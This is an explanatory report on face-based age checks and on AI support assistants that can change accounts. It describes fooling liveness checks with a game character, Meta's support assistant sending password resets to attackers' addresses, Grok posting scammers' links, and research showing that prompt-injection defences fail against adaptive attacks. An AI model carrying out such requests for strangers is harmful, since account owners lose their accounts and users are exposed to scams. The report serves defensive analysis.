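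Setting the age threshold well above the legal age can reduce the number of minors who pass as adults. Under a policy called Challenge 25, a seller asks for further proof from anyone who looks under 25, even though the legal age is 18. In NIST's results for the immigration-office photographs, one algorithm from the French company Idemia misjudged only 0.2% of boys and 0.9% of girls aged 14 to 17 as 25 or older. The worst algorithm misjudged more than a third of each group.

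Mean absolute error is a poor guide to how many underage users an algorithm will pass, because it doesn't show how many errors are large overestimates. An algorithm from the company Incode and one from the Czech Technical University had almost the same mean absolute error for young adults, 3.1 and 3.2 years. But Incode's passed 0.6% of the underage boys and 3.4% of the girls, while the university's passed 3.9% and 10%.

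Challenge 25 works for alcohol because most adults can show a document. A similar margin at 16 would send nearly every eligible teenager to a second check that many cannot complete. Some groups would also fail the scan more often, since accuracy varies with sex, region of birth and image quality. The Australian trial found that scans were less accurate for non-Caucasian users and that the training data included too few Indigenous faces.

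### Presentation attacks and liveness detection

All these errors can happen when an honest user shows the camera their own face. In a presentation attack, the user shows it something else, such as a printed photograph, a recorded video or a computer-generated face. The model may estimate the age of that face accurately, so a lower mean absolute error does not protect against the attack. NIST's age test does not cover disguises, cosmetics or presentation attacks.

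Vendors try to stop these attacks with liveness detection, separate software that checks whether a real person is in front of the camera. It may look for depth, reflections and tiny movements, or ask the user to move. An attacker might be able to imitate each of these signs. Asking for a movement defeats a printed photograph but not necessarily an animated figure. Stricter checks would probably also reject more real people with cheap cameras or bad lighting. Even perfect liveness detection would accept an older brother who scans his own face for his sister's account.

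An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds false images into the software. Vendors respond by tying the capture software closely to the camera and checking the data for signs of tampering. Processing everything on the user's device probably does not remove this risk, despite the trial's conclusion that it did for one vendor, because the person trying to cheat often owns the device.

The trial concluded that spoofing a system with an age-altered deepfake was "hard (but not entirely impossible)". Its chapter on these threats lists the vendors' defences and certificates but gives no success rates for attacks. One vendor, Rigr AI, had no liveness or injection defences in its basic product and left both to the platform.

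### Discord's check and the video-game character

On the day the UK requirement took full effect, a PC Gamer journalist got past the face check on Discord, a chat service, by showing it a video game character. The check, supplied by k-ID, asked the user to open and close their mouth, which the character could also do. The process took about thirty seconds. The Express Tribune's *Players in UK are bypassing age verification using Death Stranding 2*, citing The Verge, reports that the same character also passed Reddit's check, supplied by a different vendor, Persona.

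The character was a realistic adult man, so the age estimate was probably reasonable and the liveness check failed. These informal tests cannot show how often the trick worked or how many children used it.

In 2026, Discord announced that it would give accounts teenage settings by default worldwide, so more adults might have to prove their age. 404 Media soon reported on a tool whose makers claimed it could defeat the face check with a computer-generated man. Their claim is weaker evidence than PC Gamer's own test, but it suggests that fixing one trick will not end the problem.

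### Roblox sorts its users by age

Roblox (2025) announced that it would be the first online gaming platform to require a face check for chat, and the rule applied worldwide from January 2026. Before then, PiunikaWeb (2025) had collected complaints from adults whom the system had labelled as teenagers, teenagers it had labelled as adults, and a bearded 16-year-old whom it did not accept as 13. Complaints on social media can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people whose scans went well rarely post about them.

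In a letter to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, Roblox cited a mean absolute error of 1.4 years for users under 18, measured by an outside tester. That is low, but Roblox needs more precision than a website with a single age limit because it sorts users into five age bands. If errors follow a bell curve and Roblox assigns the band directly from the estimate, a child aged 14 and a half, in the middle of the 13–15 band, has a 39% chance of being placed in the wrong band.

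An adult website can protect children by requiring a higher estimated age, though this annoys some adults. A safety margin like this does not solve the problem on Roblox. Users in the 13–15 band can chat with children as young as nine, so an adult whose age the model underestimates may gain access to them. Raising the age boundaries would keep more children out of the adult band but put more adults in the children's bands.

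Roblox acknowledged that mistakes happen and that people share accounts. Adults can redo the scan once or show an identity document, and parents can correct a child's age once. The company also looks for behaviour that doesn't fit the recorded age. It told Ofcom that it was still assessing the overall effect of the checks, and denied that UK law specifically required them.

The age checks may have reduced the number of people using Roblox. Daily users fell from about 152 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 132 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Roblox shows off Persona age estimation as it launches age-based accounts*. The fall coincided with the new safety measures, but other causes may have contributed.

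### Australia's first months

Platforms removed 4.7 million Australian accounts by mid-January 2026 and another 310,000 by early March, according to Millennium Post's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban*. The 4.7 million figure later turned out to include duplicate and inactive accounts, so it is a poor measure of how many children left.

A survey by the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, found that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% just before or as the law took effect to 42.1% about three months later. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reports that the follow-up sample included 803 children. A ten-point fall is too large to be plausibly explained by sampling error. However, the survey had no comparison group, and some children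 may have become less willing to admit to having an account.

Use fell less than account ownership. Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids* reports that 81.5% of children in the same survey still used a restricted platform, down about four percentage points from before. This is probably partly because some children watch without logging in, which a rule about accounts does not prevent.

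Just over half of the children who kept an account said they still had it because the platform had never asked them to prove their age. In July 2026, testers opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16, and nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check*). Many children therefore did not need to fool a face scan.

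In its March report, the regulator criticised platforms for offering face scans to children who had already said they were 14 or 15, and found that some let children repeat the same check until they passed (Biometric Update, *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules, says eSafety*). In the earlier example, a 14-year-old has a 25% chance of passing one scan without a margin. With five independent attempts, the chance of passing at least once would be about three in four. In practice, repeated attempts would raise the chance by less, because a model tends to make similar mistakes about the same face.

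The regulator opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. A Senate committee has since endorsed a bill that would double the penalties and give the regulator stronger powers to demand documents.

### Whether an imperfect check is worth having

Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, compares the law to the introduction of compulsory seatbelts, which some people also said could not be done. Her office considers face estimation effective at confirming that someone is much older or younger than the limit, but accepts that it makes more errors near 16. NIST's Challenge 25 results support the first point. The fall in account ownership suggests that even a poorly applied rule can have some effect, though it does not show that children are safer or that the face scans caused the fall.

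The Australian Government went further and cited the trial as evidence that age checks are effective, practical and achievable. That claim is hard to reconcile with systems that accepted 73% of 15-year-olds when the age limit was 16, unless platforms add a margin to the limit and a good second check.

Critics have also attacked the trial itself. The chair of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, resigned from its advisory board, and the group argued that the evidence contradicted some of the preliminary claims. The Free Speech Union of Australia objected that the trial team had appointed the report's only peer reviewer. Some citations were also faulty, including some that named ChatGPT as their source, according to a Guardian investigation cited in Biometric Update's *Australian age assurance regulator a step closer to stronger investigatory powers*. The organisation that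 ran the trial said only three citations were in question and gave innocent explanations for them. These criticisms are good reasons to distrust the report's more flattering summaries, but weaker reasons to distrust its error tables, which make the vendors look bad.

The Discord and Reddit tests support the claim that the checks are easy to defeat, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many children defeat them. In Australia, the better-documented failure is that platforms often did not check at all.

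Privacy depends mainly on the method. Discord says its video selfies never leave the user's device, while its alternative requires the user to upload an identity document. Most vendors in the Australian trial said they deleted face images after use, but some let the client decide how long to keep data. The trial relied partly on the vendors' own statements and interviews.

A safety margin makes the privacy problem worse because it sends more people to the second check. With the three-year margin in the example, 63% of people who have just turned 18 would fail the face scan for a service whose limit is 16. If the only alternative is an identity document, the platform or its vendor must handle documents from most of these users, and a thief can do much more with a passport scan than with an estimated age.

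## AI assistants that can change accounts or speak for the platform

A mistake in account recovery can give a thief someone else's account, including years of private messages. In spring 2026, thieves took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support assistant to send password resets to email addresses they controlled.

### How the Instagram attack worked

Meta announced the assistant in December 2025 and extended it to all Facebook and Instagram accounts in March 2026. Locked-out users had long complained that they could not reach a person, and automated support costs less than staff. Meta advertised that the assistant could reset passwords and promised "Solutions, not just suggestions", according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

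Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the attack that pro-Iranian hackers released on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises where an internet connection comes from, to appear to be near the target's home town. The attacker then requested a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let the attacker choose a new password.

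The VPN apparently helped because Meta treated a familiar location as a sign that the user was genuine. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reports that Meta, in its December announcement, said its systems recognised users' usual devices and familiar locations "better than ever". Location is weak evidence of identity because everyone else in town shares it and many people mention their home town in their profile.

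Meta's own description, in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, differs slightly. The company calls the tool High Touch Support and says locked-out users could ask it to email them a password-reset link. If someone gave an address that did not belong to the account, the system sent the link there instead of refusing. Meta does not mention a one-time code or linking a new address to the account. The result for the victim was the same, because anyone who could read the inbox that received the link could set the password.

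According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach occurred on 17 April and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May. The attacks may have started earlier, since 404 Media found that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March. Meta discovered the breach the same day instructions began to spread widely on Telegram, so the publicity may have alerted the company before its own monitoring did.

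In March, Meta had promoted its AI as a way to prevent account takeovers. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety* (2026) quotes Meta's claim that the system could detect a suspicious combination of a new location, a changed password and an edited profile. But an attacker could hide the new location with a VPN, and a password change through Meta's own recovery tool may have looked legitimate.

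Attackers defaced the account of the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force and reportedly took over one belonging to the beauty retailer Sephora. They also took short usernames, which collectors buy, and claimed that the stolen names were worth more than half a million dollars. Someone posted pro-Iranian images from the Obama White House account, which had been inactive since 2017. Meta confirmed that hack but disputed that the attackers had used the support assistant, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

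Meta announced on Monday 1 June that it had fixed the problem. On Tuesday, more users reported losing their accounts, and people on Telegram claimed that the method still worked. This doesn't prove that the fix failed, because some owners may have noticed an earlier theft only on Tuesday, and anyone selling stolen usernames or instructions had a reason to claim that the method still worked. Meta says in its letter that it disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it identified the attack.

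### What the figure of 20,225 covers

Meta told Maine's attorney general that the breach had affected 20,225 people. It counted users without two-factor authentication if someone had reset their password through the tool and an unauthorised person had probably logged in to their account. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

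Meta calls its count an upper bound because some of the people who logged in may have been the real owners. The tool was meant for people who had lost access to their accounts, and some of them had presumably lost their old email address too. An honest user who gave a new address would look much like a thief in Meta's records.

Some reports presented the upper bound as a minimum. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, wrote that Meta notified "at least" 20,225 people. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* correctly explains that the true number could be smaller. It could be larger only if Meta's records missed some cases, for example because attacks began before 17 April.

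It is also unclear whether the figure covers only the United States, as stated in ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026). Companies filling in Maine's form report the total number of people affected, including the state's residents. Meta reported 30 potentially affected users in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, or about 20 per million people. At that rate, fewer than 7,000 users would have been affected across the United States. The total therefore probably includes other countries, although thieves looking for valuable usernames may have found more of them in California or New York.

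### Accounts with two-factor authentication

Early reports differed on whether two-factor authentication had helped. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the attackers had bypassed it entirely, while The Next Web wrote that it might have blocked some takeovers.

Meta's letter answers the question about as well as public evidence can. Meta said that an attacker who reset a password could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication. Meta has an interest in making the damage look small, but the hackers, who had an interest in exaggerating it, also said their method failed on every account with two-factor authentication. On 10 June, Engadget corrected its article to say that attackers had targeted such accounts with password resets but had not taken them over.

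The confusion probably arose because the attackers could reset the password even on an account protected by two-factor authentication. Its owner might have received a reset message, or found that the old password no longer worked, and reasonably concluded that someone had broken in. But the attacker still needed a code from the owner's phone to log in, and the assistant could not supply it. If Meta had also let the assistant turn off two-factor authentication for people who had lost their phones, this protection might have failed.

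### Prompt injection or a software bug

Security experts told Reuters that the attack was a form of prompt injection (Khaleej Times, *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, 2026). Meta told the attorneys general that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". The company blamed "a bug in a separate code path" that kept the system from checking whether the address a user gave matched the one on the account. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, thought that the case hardly qualified as prompt injection and that Meta should not have connected a support bot to a function that could give away an account in one step.

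Whether this was a prompt injection depends on Meta's instructions to the assistant, which Meta has not published. If the instructions allowed it to use only the address on file, the attackers got it to break that rule, and the experts are right. If the instructions let it pass on any address the user typed, the assistant followed them, and the fault was in the software that accepted the address.

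The public evidence fits Meta's explanation slightly better. The request in the video was short and polite and did not try to override any instructions. Attacks that persuade a model to break a rule often work only some of the time, while a missing check would let the request through every time. However, nobody outside Meta knows how often the request failed. Meta also has a reason to prefer its explanation, because it had pledged up to $145 billion for AI infrastructure, and an ordinary bug reflects less badly on that plan than an assistant that strangers can manipulate.

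If the experts are right, other assistants with similar powers are at risk even when the software around them works as intended. Meta could train the model to refuse false requests, but attackers could look for new wording, and Meta would have to retest each new version of the model. If training made the assistant refuse 99.9% of false requests, a program that opened 10,000 chats a day would still take over about ten accounts a day.

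If Meta is right that the bug was in ordinary software, a programmer can fix it permanently, and replacing the model would not have helped. Attackers might also have been able to exploit it without the assistant, if an ordinary web form used the same code. Meta says it is reviewing similar recovery systems across its platforms, which fits that explanation, since other tools might share the software.

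Before relaunching the tool, Meta plans to fix the check so that the system compares the address with existing account information before starting a password reset. That repair would be right under either explanation, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Meta's instructions to the assistant and a log of what the assistant sent to the reset software would show which explanation is correct.

A court or a regulator could demand those records. Meta notified at least three states, as breach laws require, and told Maine that it would notify users on 19 June. Sites such as ClassActionU have advertised for people who want to join a class action, but these advertisements do not show that a lawsuit has been filed.

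In an earlier case, the *Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleged that Meta did nothing for people who lost their accounts to hackers, because it had drastically cut its customer support team in late 2022 and early 2023. The complaint cited a letter from state attorneys general about a rise of 270% to 740% in complaints of account takeovers within a year. Officials from 41 states and territories had jointly pressed Meta to protect its users better, according to NAAG's *A Bipartisan Coalition of 41 Attorneys General Call on Meta*. The lawsuit predates the support assistant, so it cannot establish what went wrong in 2026.

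### An authorisation check outside the model

An authorisation check would have stopped the attack under either explanation. When the assistant requests a password reset, ordinary software compares the email address on the account with the one the user gave, and sends nothing if they differ. An attacker may convince the model, but the model cannot change the result of the comparison. If Meta is right about the bug, the system failed to make this comparison.

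In a simpler design, the assistant could specify only the account. The software would then send the link to the address on file, so nothing a user typed could redirect it.

Borecraft's *Instagram's AI support bot got talked into resetting strangers' passwords* (2026), a blog post based on press reports, recommends that the software that resets passwords trust a request from the assistant no more than one from an anonymous visitor, because an anonymous visitor may have written it. The danger comes from giving the assistant its own credential, a digital key that lets it use internal systems. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised, and tells companies to verify whom an AI agent is acting for. In Meta's case, the credential could show that a request came from the support assistant, but not that the person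 in the chat owned the account.

A check helps only if every request has to pass through it. Meta's explanation implies that the company meant to compare the addresses but that one route through the software skipped the comparison. Programmers can reduce this risk by putting the check inside the function that sends the reset link, so that the web form, the assistant and any future tool all have to use it. They can also run an automated test that requests a reset to the wrong address through every route and raises an alarm if a link arrives.

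Some honest users are harder to help because they can no longer open the email account on file, and a strict comparison locks them out along with the thieves. The platform needs another way to identify them, such as a recovery code saved earlier or a device they have used for years. It could also send a warning about the change to the old address and phone number, then wait three days before making it. An owner who reads the warning can stop a thief, but the warning would not protect an abandoned account whose old inbox nobody opens. An assistant can explain these options and collect the evidence, as long as other software or a trained employee makes the decision.

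Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers can also trick human staff into giving them access to accounts. The Next Web is therefore too confident in arguing that a human support agent would have verified the requester's identity. An authorisation check protects against mistakes by both AI assistants and human staff, provided that no employee can override it alone.

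An assistant makes the same mistake as an employee, but on a larger scale. An employee can handle only a few cases at once and may grow suspicious after the tenth similar request, while a platform can run thousands of copies of an assistant that all respond in much the same way. If all 20,225 cases were thefts, the attackers took over an average of 460 accounts a day.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

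Checks outside the model matter because nobody has found a reliable way to make a language model ignore instructions in the material it reads. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a list of numbers. In a typical model, each of many layers then adjusts every token's numbers using those of the tokens before it. The model uses the result to calculate how likely each possible next token is, and software picks one and repeats the process.

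The model processes instructions and data through the same calculation. Developers put special markers between the parts and train the model to give the operator's instructions priority. But the markers are also tokens, and the model has learned what they mean only from examples. It therefore usually follows the operator's instructions, but an unusual piece of text can sometimes cause it to disregard them.

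Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, by sending the database a fixed command with a placeholder and sending the user's text separately. The database has already parsed the command, so it treats the text as data even if it looks like another command. A language model has no separate place for data because it processes all its input in the same calculation.

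An assistant that ignored all instructions in the data it reads would also be less useful. A user might ask it to read an email from a landlord and do what the landlord wants. The assistant has to act on that email but ignore a spam message with a similar request, and it has to distinguish the two by what the user wants, not by the form of the text.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) called prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" (large language models). The security blog mbgsec welcomed this admission in a post also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), but complained that AI laboratories had been claiming only months earlier that the problem could be fixed.

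Even perfectly separating instructions from data might not have protected Instagram, because the attackers typed their request into the chat, where users are supposed to give instructions. The assistant could have correctly classified the request as a user's instruction without establishing whether that user owned the account.

### Grok and the scammers' links

An assistant can also do harm without access to private accounts, if people or software trust what it posts. Scammers were getting Grok, X's assistant, to publish links that X did not allow in advertisements, according to a post on X on 3 September 2025 by Nati Tal, head of research at the security company Guardio (ForkLog, 2025).

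The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025) explains that X let advertisers promote text, images and videos but not links. Scammers promoted adult videos as bait and put a link in a small field below the player, which X apparently did not scan. They then asked Grok in a reply where the video came from. Grok read the field and posted the link under the advertisement.

ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X's Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* points out that the links gained credibility because they appeared in posts by X's own system. Tal added that a mention by Grok could improve a link's standing with search engines. The links led to fake CAPTCHA tests, information-stealing software, and other scams.

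Guardio found hundreds of accounts doing this within a few days. Each had posted hundreds or thousands of similar posts, usually continuing for several days until X suspended it. The promoted posts received between 100,000 and more than five million impressions, according to Tal's figures in Notebookcheck's *Scammers are using X's Grok AI to spread malicious links*. An impression means that a post appeared on a screen, so these figures do not measure how many people saw Grok's reply, clicked the link or lost money. The press reports all rely on Tal and Guardio, so they do not independently confirm the findings.

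The weakness was that X kept links out of advertisements but let its own assistant post them. The scammers asked Grok an ordinary question, and it gave an accurate answer from the information attached to the video. It would be a stretch to call this prompt injection, because nothing in the reports suggests that the scammers overrode an instruction from X.

The authorisation check for this problem would test Grok's replies before X publishes them. ThaiCERT recommends scanning every field of a post and filtering the links in Grok's answers. A filter that looks for known malicious sites will miss new ones, and scammers can register a new address cheaply. X could instead refuse to publish any link that Grok takes from an advertisement, though users who ask where a video came from would sometimes get a less helpful answer. Guardio reported the problem to X, and ThaiCERT wrote that fixes were under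 way.

Blocking links in Grok's answers would not stop every attack that exploits people's trust in Grok. Altered photographs also made it call real events fake, and those answers could mislead people without containing a link.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published its Agents Rule of Two on 31 October 2025, exactly seven months before it discovered the Instagram breach. The rule is meant to limit the damage from prompt injection while the underlying weakness remains unsolved. It concerns three properties of an AI agent:

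- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session. If it needs all three, Meta says it should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the company must use "another reliable means of validation".

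Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, which reads a user's mail and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions to collect the user's private emails and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, because the assistant has to read the spam, open the inbox and send a message. The developer can stop the attack by letting Email-Bot read only mail from trusted senders, by giving it no access to real private data, or by requiring the user to approve each message before it goes out.

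In this comparison of assistants, the entries for Grok are based on the assumption that its public replies draw only on public material.

| Assistant | A: untrustworthy inputs | B: sensitive access | C: changes or outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email-Bot | Yes, mail from anyone | Yes, the inbox | Yes, it sends mail |
| Instagram's support assistant | Yes, messages from anyone claiming to own an account | Yes, account recovery | Yes, it triggers password resets |
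| Grok replying on X | Yes, posts by strangers | No | Yes, it posts publicly |

The support assistant had all three properties and needed each of them to serve its purpose. It had to accept messages from people who were not logged in, because they were locked out. Without access to account recovery or the ability to start a reset, it could only have explained the help pages.

The assistant therefore needed supervision or reliable validation. Having a person approve every reset would bring back much of the work that Meta wanted to automate, and a tired employee might approve requests without reading them. Meta acknowledges that people may blindly confirm a warning. For most users, ordinary software could easily have validated the request by comparing the email addresses. If Meta intended the assistant to enforce the restriction by itself, it broke its own rule. If Meta meant to have software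 compare the addresses and a bug prevented it, the design followed the rule but the finished product did not.

The scam worked even though Grok satisfies the rule by having only two of the three properties. Meta warns that the rule does not cover less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. The rule is based on what an agent can read and do, not on how much people trust it, so a link from Grok would be rated the same as that link from an unknown account.

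The rule is also easier to apply to a personal assistant than to customer support. Email-Bot works for an honest user, and the attacker is a stranger who sends it a message, whereas a support assistant may be talking to the attacker. Suppose a support assistant can look up private account details but can't change anything or message anyone else. A developer might decide that it lacks property C and passes the test, but if an impostor asks for the account owner's phone number, the assistant's ordinary reply discloses it. For an assistant that serves strangers, the developer has to count each reply as outside communication and check who is asking before the model receives any private data.

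## Why platforms deploy weakly secured models

Meta published a rule for limiting the damage from prompt injection seven months before it discovered that thieves had used its support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. Someone at the company clearly understood the danger, so ignorance alone cannot explain the failure.

Four other explanations are plausible. Perhaps nobody knows how to secure such models fully. The people who build them may work apart from the people who secure the company's other software. The company may keep the savings from automation while its users bear most of the losses. Or researchers may have concentrated on attacks that real attackers rarely use, so that companies ignore the research or defend against the wrong attacks.

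### The impossibility argument

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that some very large models cannot be both highly accurate and secure if they learn from users' data, some users are malicious, and the honest users differ greatly from one another. These models have an enormous number of parameters because the most accurate ones memorise much of their training data. The argument is meant to cover both language models and sophisticated ranking systems.

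Training a model consists largely of averaging. At each step, software calculates which changes to the parameters would better fit each user's data, then applies the average of those changes, so anyone who can shift that average can influence how the model behaves.

Suppose 1,000 accounts rate a video, 990 with −1 and ten with +1, and the platform knows that up to ten accounts may be fake. If the ten accounts that gave +1 are fake, the average rating from real accounts is −1. If those ten are real and ten of the others are fake, the average from real accounts is (−980 + 10)/990, or about −0.98. The platform sees the same ratings in both cases, so any method of averaging gives the same answer, which must be wrong by about 0.01 or more in at least one case.

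In general, if f of N users are malicious and all the values lie within a distance Δ of the centre, no method can guarantee an error smaller than

f/(N − f) × Δ.

Models with more parameters have a larger Δ. If users' values can differ by about 1 in each of d parameters, they can lie √d from the centre. El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that for a model with a trillion parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, nobody can guarantee a squared error below a million.

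The unavoidable squared error of a million is small compared with how widely honest users can vary. It corresponds to a distance of 1,000, which is 0.1% of the million that can separate an honest user from the centre. Spread evenly, the error is 0.001 per parameter. An attacker would try to concentrate it where it does the most harm, but the theorem does not cover how much worse the model's recommendations would become.

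A second theorem shows that if removing any one person's data must leave the model almost unchanged, to protect privacy, then the squared error grows roughly with (d/N)², where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of users. An accurate model therefore needs far more users than parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters would need more users than there are people in the world.

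### Where practice may escape it

The poisoning theorem assumes that the software cannot distinguish malicious users from honest ones. A platform often can, at least partly, because it knows when an account was opened, which phone number it used and which other accounts behave the same way. Every fake account it removes lowers f. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider it very optimistic to assume that only one user in a thousand is malicious, and note that Facebook removed six billion fake accounts in 2019. But that figure does not show what share of the remaining accounts were fake.

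The problem also largely disappears when honest users resemble one another. Other researchers have proved that training can withstand false data if most users are honest and each supplies enough examples of the same kind. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that different people usually label the same image similarly. A moderation classifier is close to this case if its labels come from reviewers who share a single rulebook, but a ranking system is far from it because its purpose is to learn how people's tastes differ.

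The theorem also covers attackers who can submit any values they like to the average, while a platform's users can submit only likes, posts and other data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that false data can do as much damage as false values, but that proof is for linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than the neural networks that platforms use.

The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone can make a ranking system immune to fake accounts, but it does not show that today's level of manipulation is unavoidable. It also concerns only training, so it does not apply to attacks that use an altered photograph, someone else's face or a persuasive message to a support assistant.

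### Defences that fail once attackers adapt

The best evidence of a technical limit on protecting finished models from attack is the number of defences that researchers have broken. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model produce what its developer has forbidden. Most of the papers that proposed these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

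Attacks succeeded far more often when they were adapted to each defence. Two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested try to keep a model focused on its user's request, one by marking trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Against a fixed set of known attacks, they let through as few as 1%. When software kept revising the attack in response to the results, more than 95% got through. The researchers also held a contest with over 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario.

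Nasr and colleagues gave themselves plenty of computing power and chose not to study how much effort each attack needed. An attacker on a real platform has less time and may lose the account after a few dozen attempts. The results show that these defences offer no guarantee, but a defence can still be useful if it stops people who try only once or twice.

A company also cannot patch a model the way it patches ordinary code, because no single line of the model produces a mistake. The company can train the model on examples of the mistake, but this may not cover variations and can change other answers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of translation software that assigned genders to people when translating from Turkish, which has gender-neutral pronouns. The problem was fixed in 2018 but turned up again with Hungarian in 2021.

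The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now tells developers to plan for prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, writes that it may never be fully preventable. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its special powers for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

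David C therefore recommends fixed safeguards outside the model. One rule, which he takes from a discussion on X, is that a model reading someone's text should not be able to do anything that person can't. A stranger cannot redirect an Instagram user's reset link, so under this rule an assistant talking to a stranger could not do so either. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

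Strangers can fool a model because of the technical limit, but the company still decides what a fooled model can do.

### What surveys of practitioners found

Kumar and colleagues (2020) conducted the first widely cited interviews on the subject for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, speaking to 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. Only two built their machine-learning systems from scratch, and ten relied on services from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Anderson (2021), apparently referring to the same interviews, wrote in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* that almost 90% of organisations were not equipped to protect their models. The sample contained no start-ups and many organisations particularly interested in security, so the share among all organisations may have been higher.

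*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners by Kathrin Grosse and others, found that organisations facing more threats had more defences. That looks more like setting priorities than neglect. A study of 72 practitioners by Boenisch and others found low awareness of security and privacy threats, partly because developers put functionality first.

More recent work suggests that little has changed. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes security as a minor factor in machine-learning development. It also warns that people who do not distinguish model security from ordinary IT security can overestimate the protection they already have. However, the paper draws on earlier studies, including the one by Boenisch, so it is weak evidence about practice in 2025.

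*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports new interviews with 15 people in industry. Some thought security was not keeping up with the technology. One difficulty was that companies could not assure their own clients that an AI system was secure, because the vendor who supplied it had not assured them. Customers had become more interested in security, but the security systems had not changed.

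Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* that people with a background in cybersecurity tended to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference to people's concern. This may help explain why the people who build models overlook such attacks.

But the survey had only 12 participants, some of them recruited at a cybersecurity conference in 2023. The two tests for a security background gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, and the two for a machine-learning background gave 0.056 and 0.101. A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if no real link exists, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is below 0.05. With only 12 people, the difference between 0.035 and 0.056 is almost meaningless.

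The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also argues, without a survey, that organisations are adding AI to their products faster than security teams can examine them, and that developers lack practical guidance.

None of these studies focuses on large social media companies, which have far more security staff than most of the organisations sampled. Microsoft set up a team in 2018 to attack its own AI systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. The team finds problems, and the product teams have to fix them. This separation makes the testers more independent, but problems go unfixed if the product team has other priorities.

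Something similar could have happened at Meta, which is large enough to employ people who understand prompt injection and still release a product that none of them has examined. This is a guess, because no public record shows whether the people who developed the Rule of Two reviewed the support assistant.

### Savings for the company, losses for its users

In March 2026, Meta launched the support assistant worldwide and, on the same day, announced plans to rely less on outside companies for moderation, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. These companies include Accenture, which has supplied post reviewers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta benefits directly from spending less on contractors.

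Meta also cited benefits to users. Meta (2026) said the newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and that in one test they reduced views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7%. These are the company's own figures, but the language claim points to a real advantage, because people who write in a language that no reviewer reads may otherwise get no useful moderation.

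A platform's interests can diverge from those of its users. Suppose an AI assistant saves a platform $40 million a year in staff costs but lets thieves steal 20,000 accounts. Each theft costs the account's owner $500 and the platform $50.

| | Platform | Users | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings on staff | +$40 million | $0 | +$40 million |
| Losses from thefts | −$1 million | −$10 million | −$11 million |
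| Result without a safeguard | +$39 million | −$10 million | +$29 million |
| Result with a $3 million safeguard that stops all thefts | +$37 million | $0 | +$37 million |

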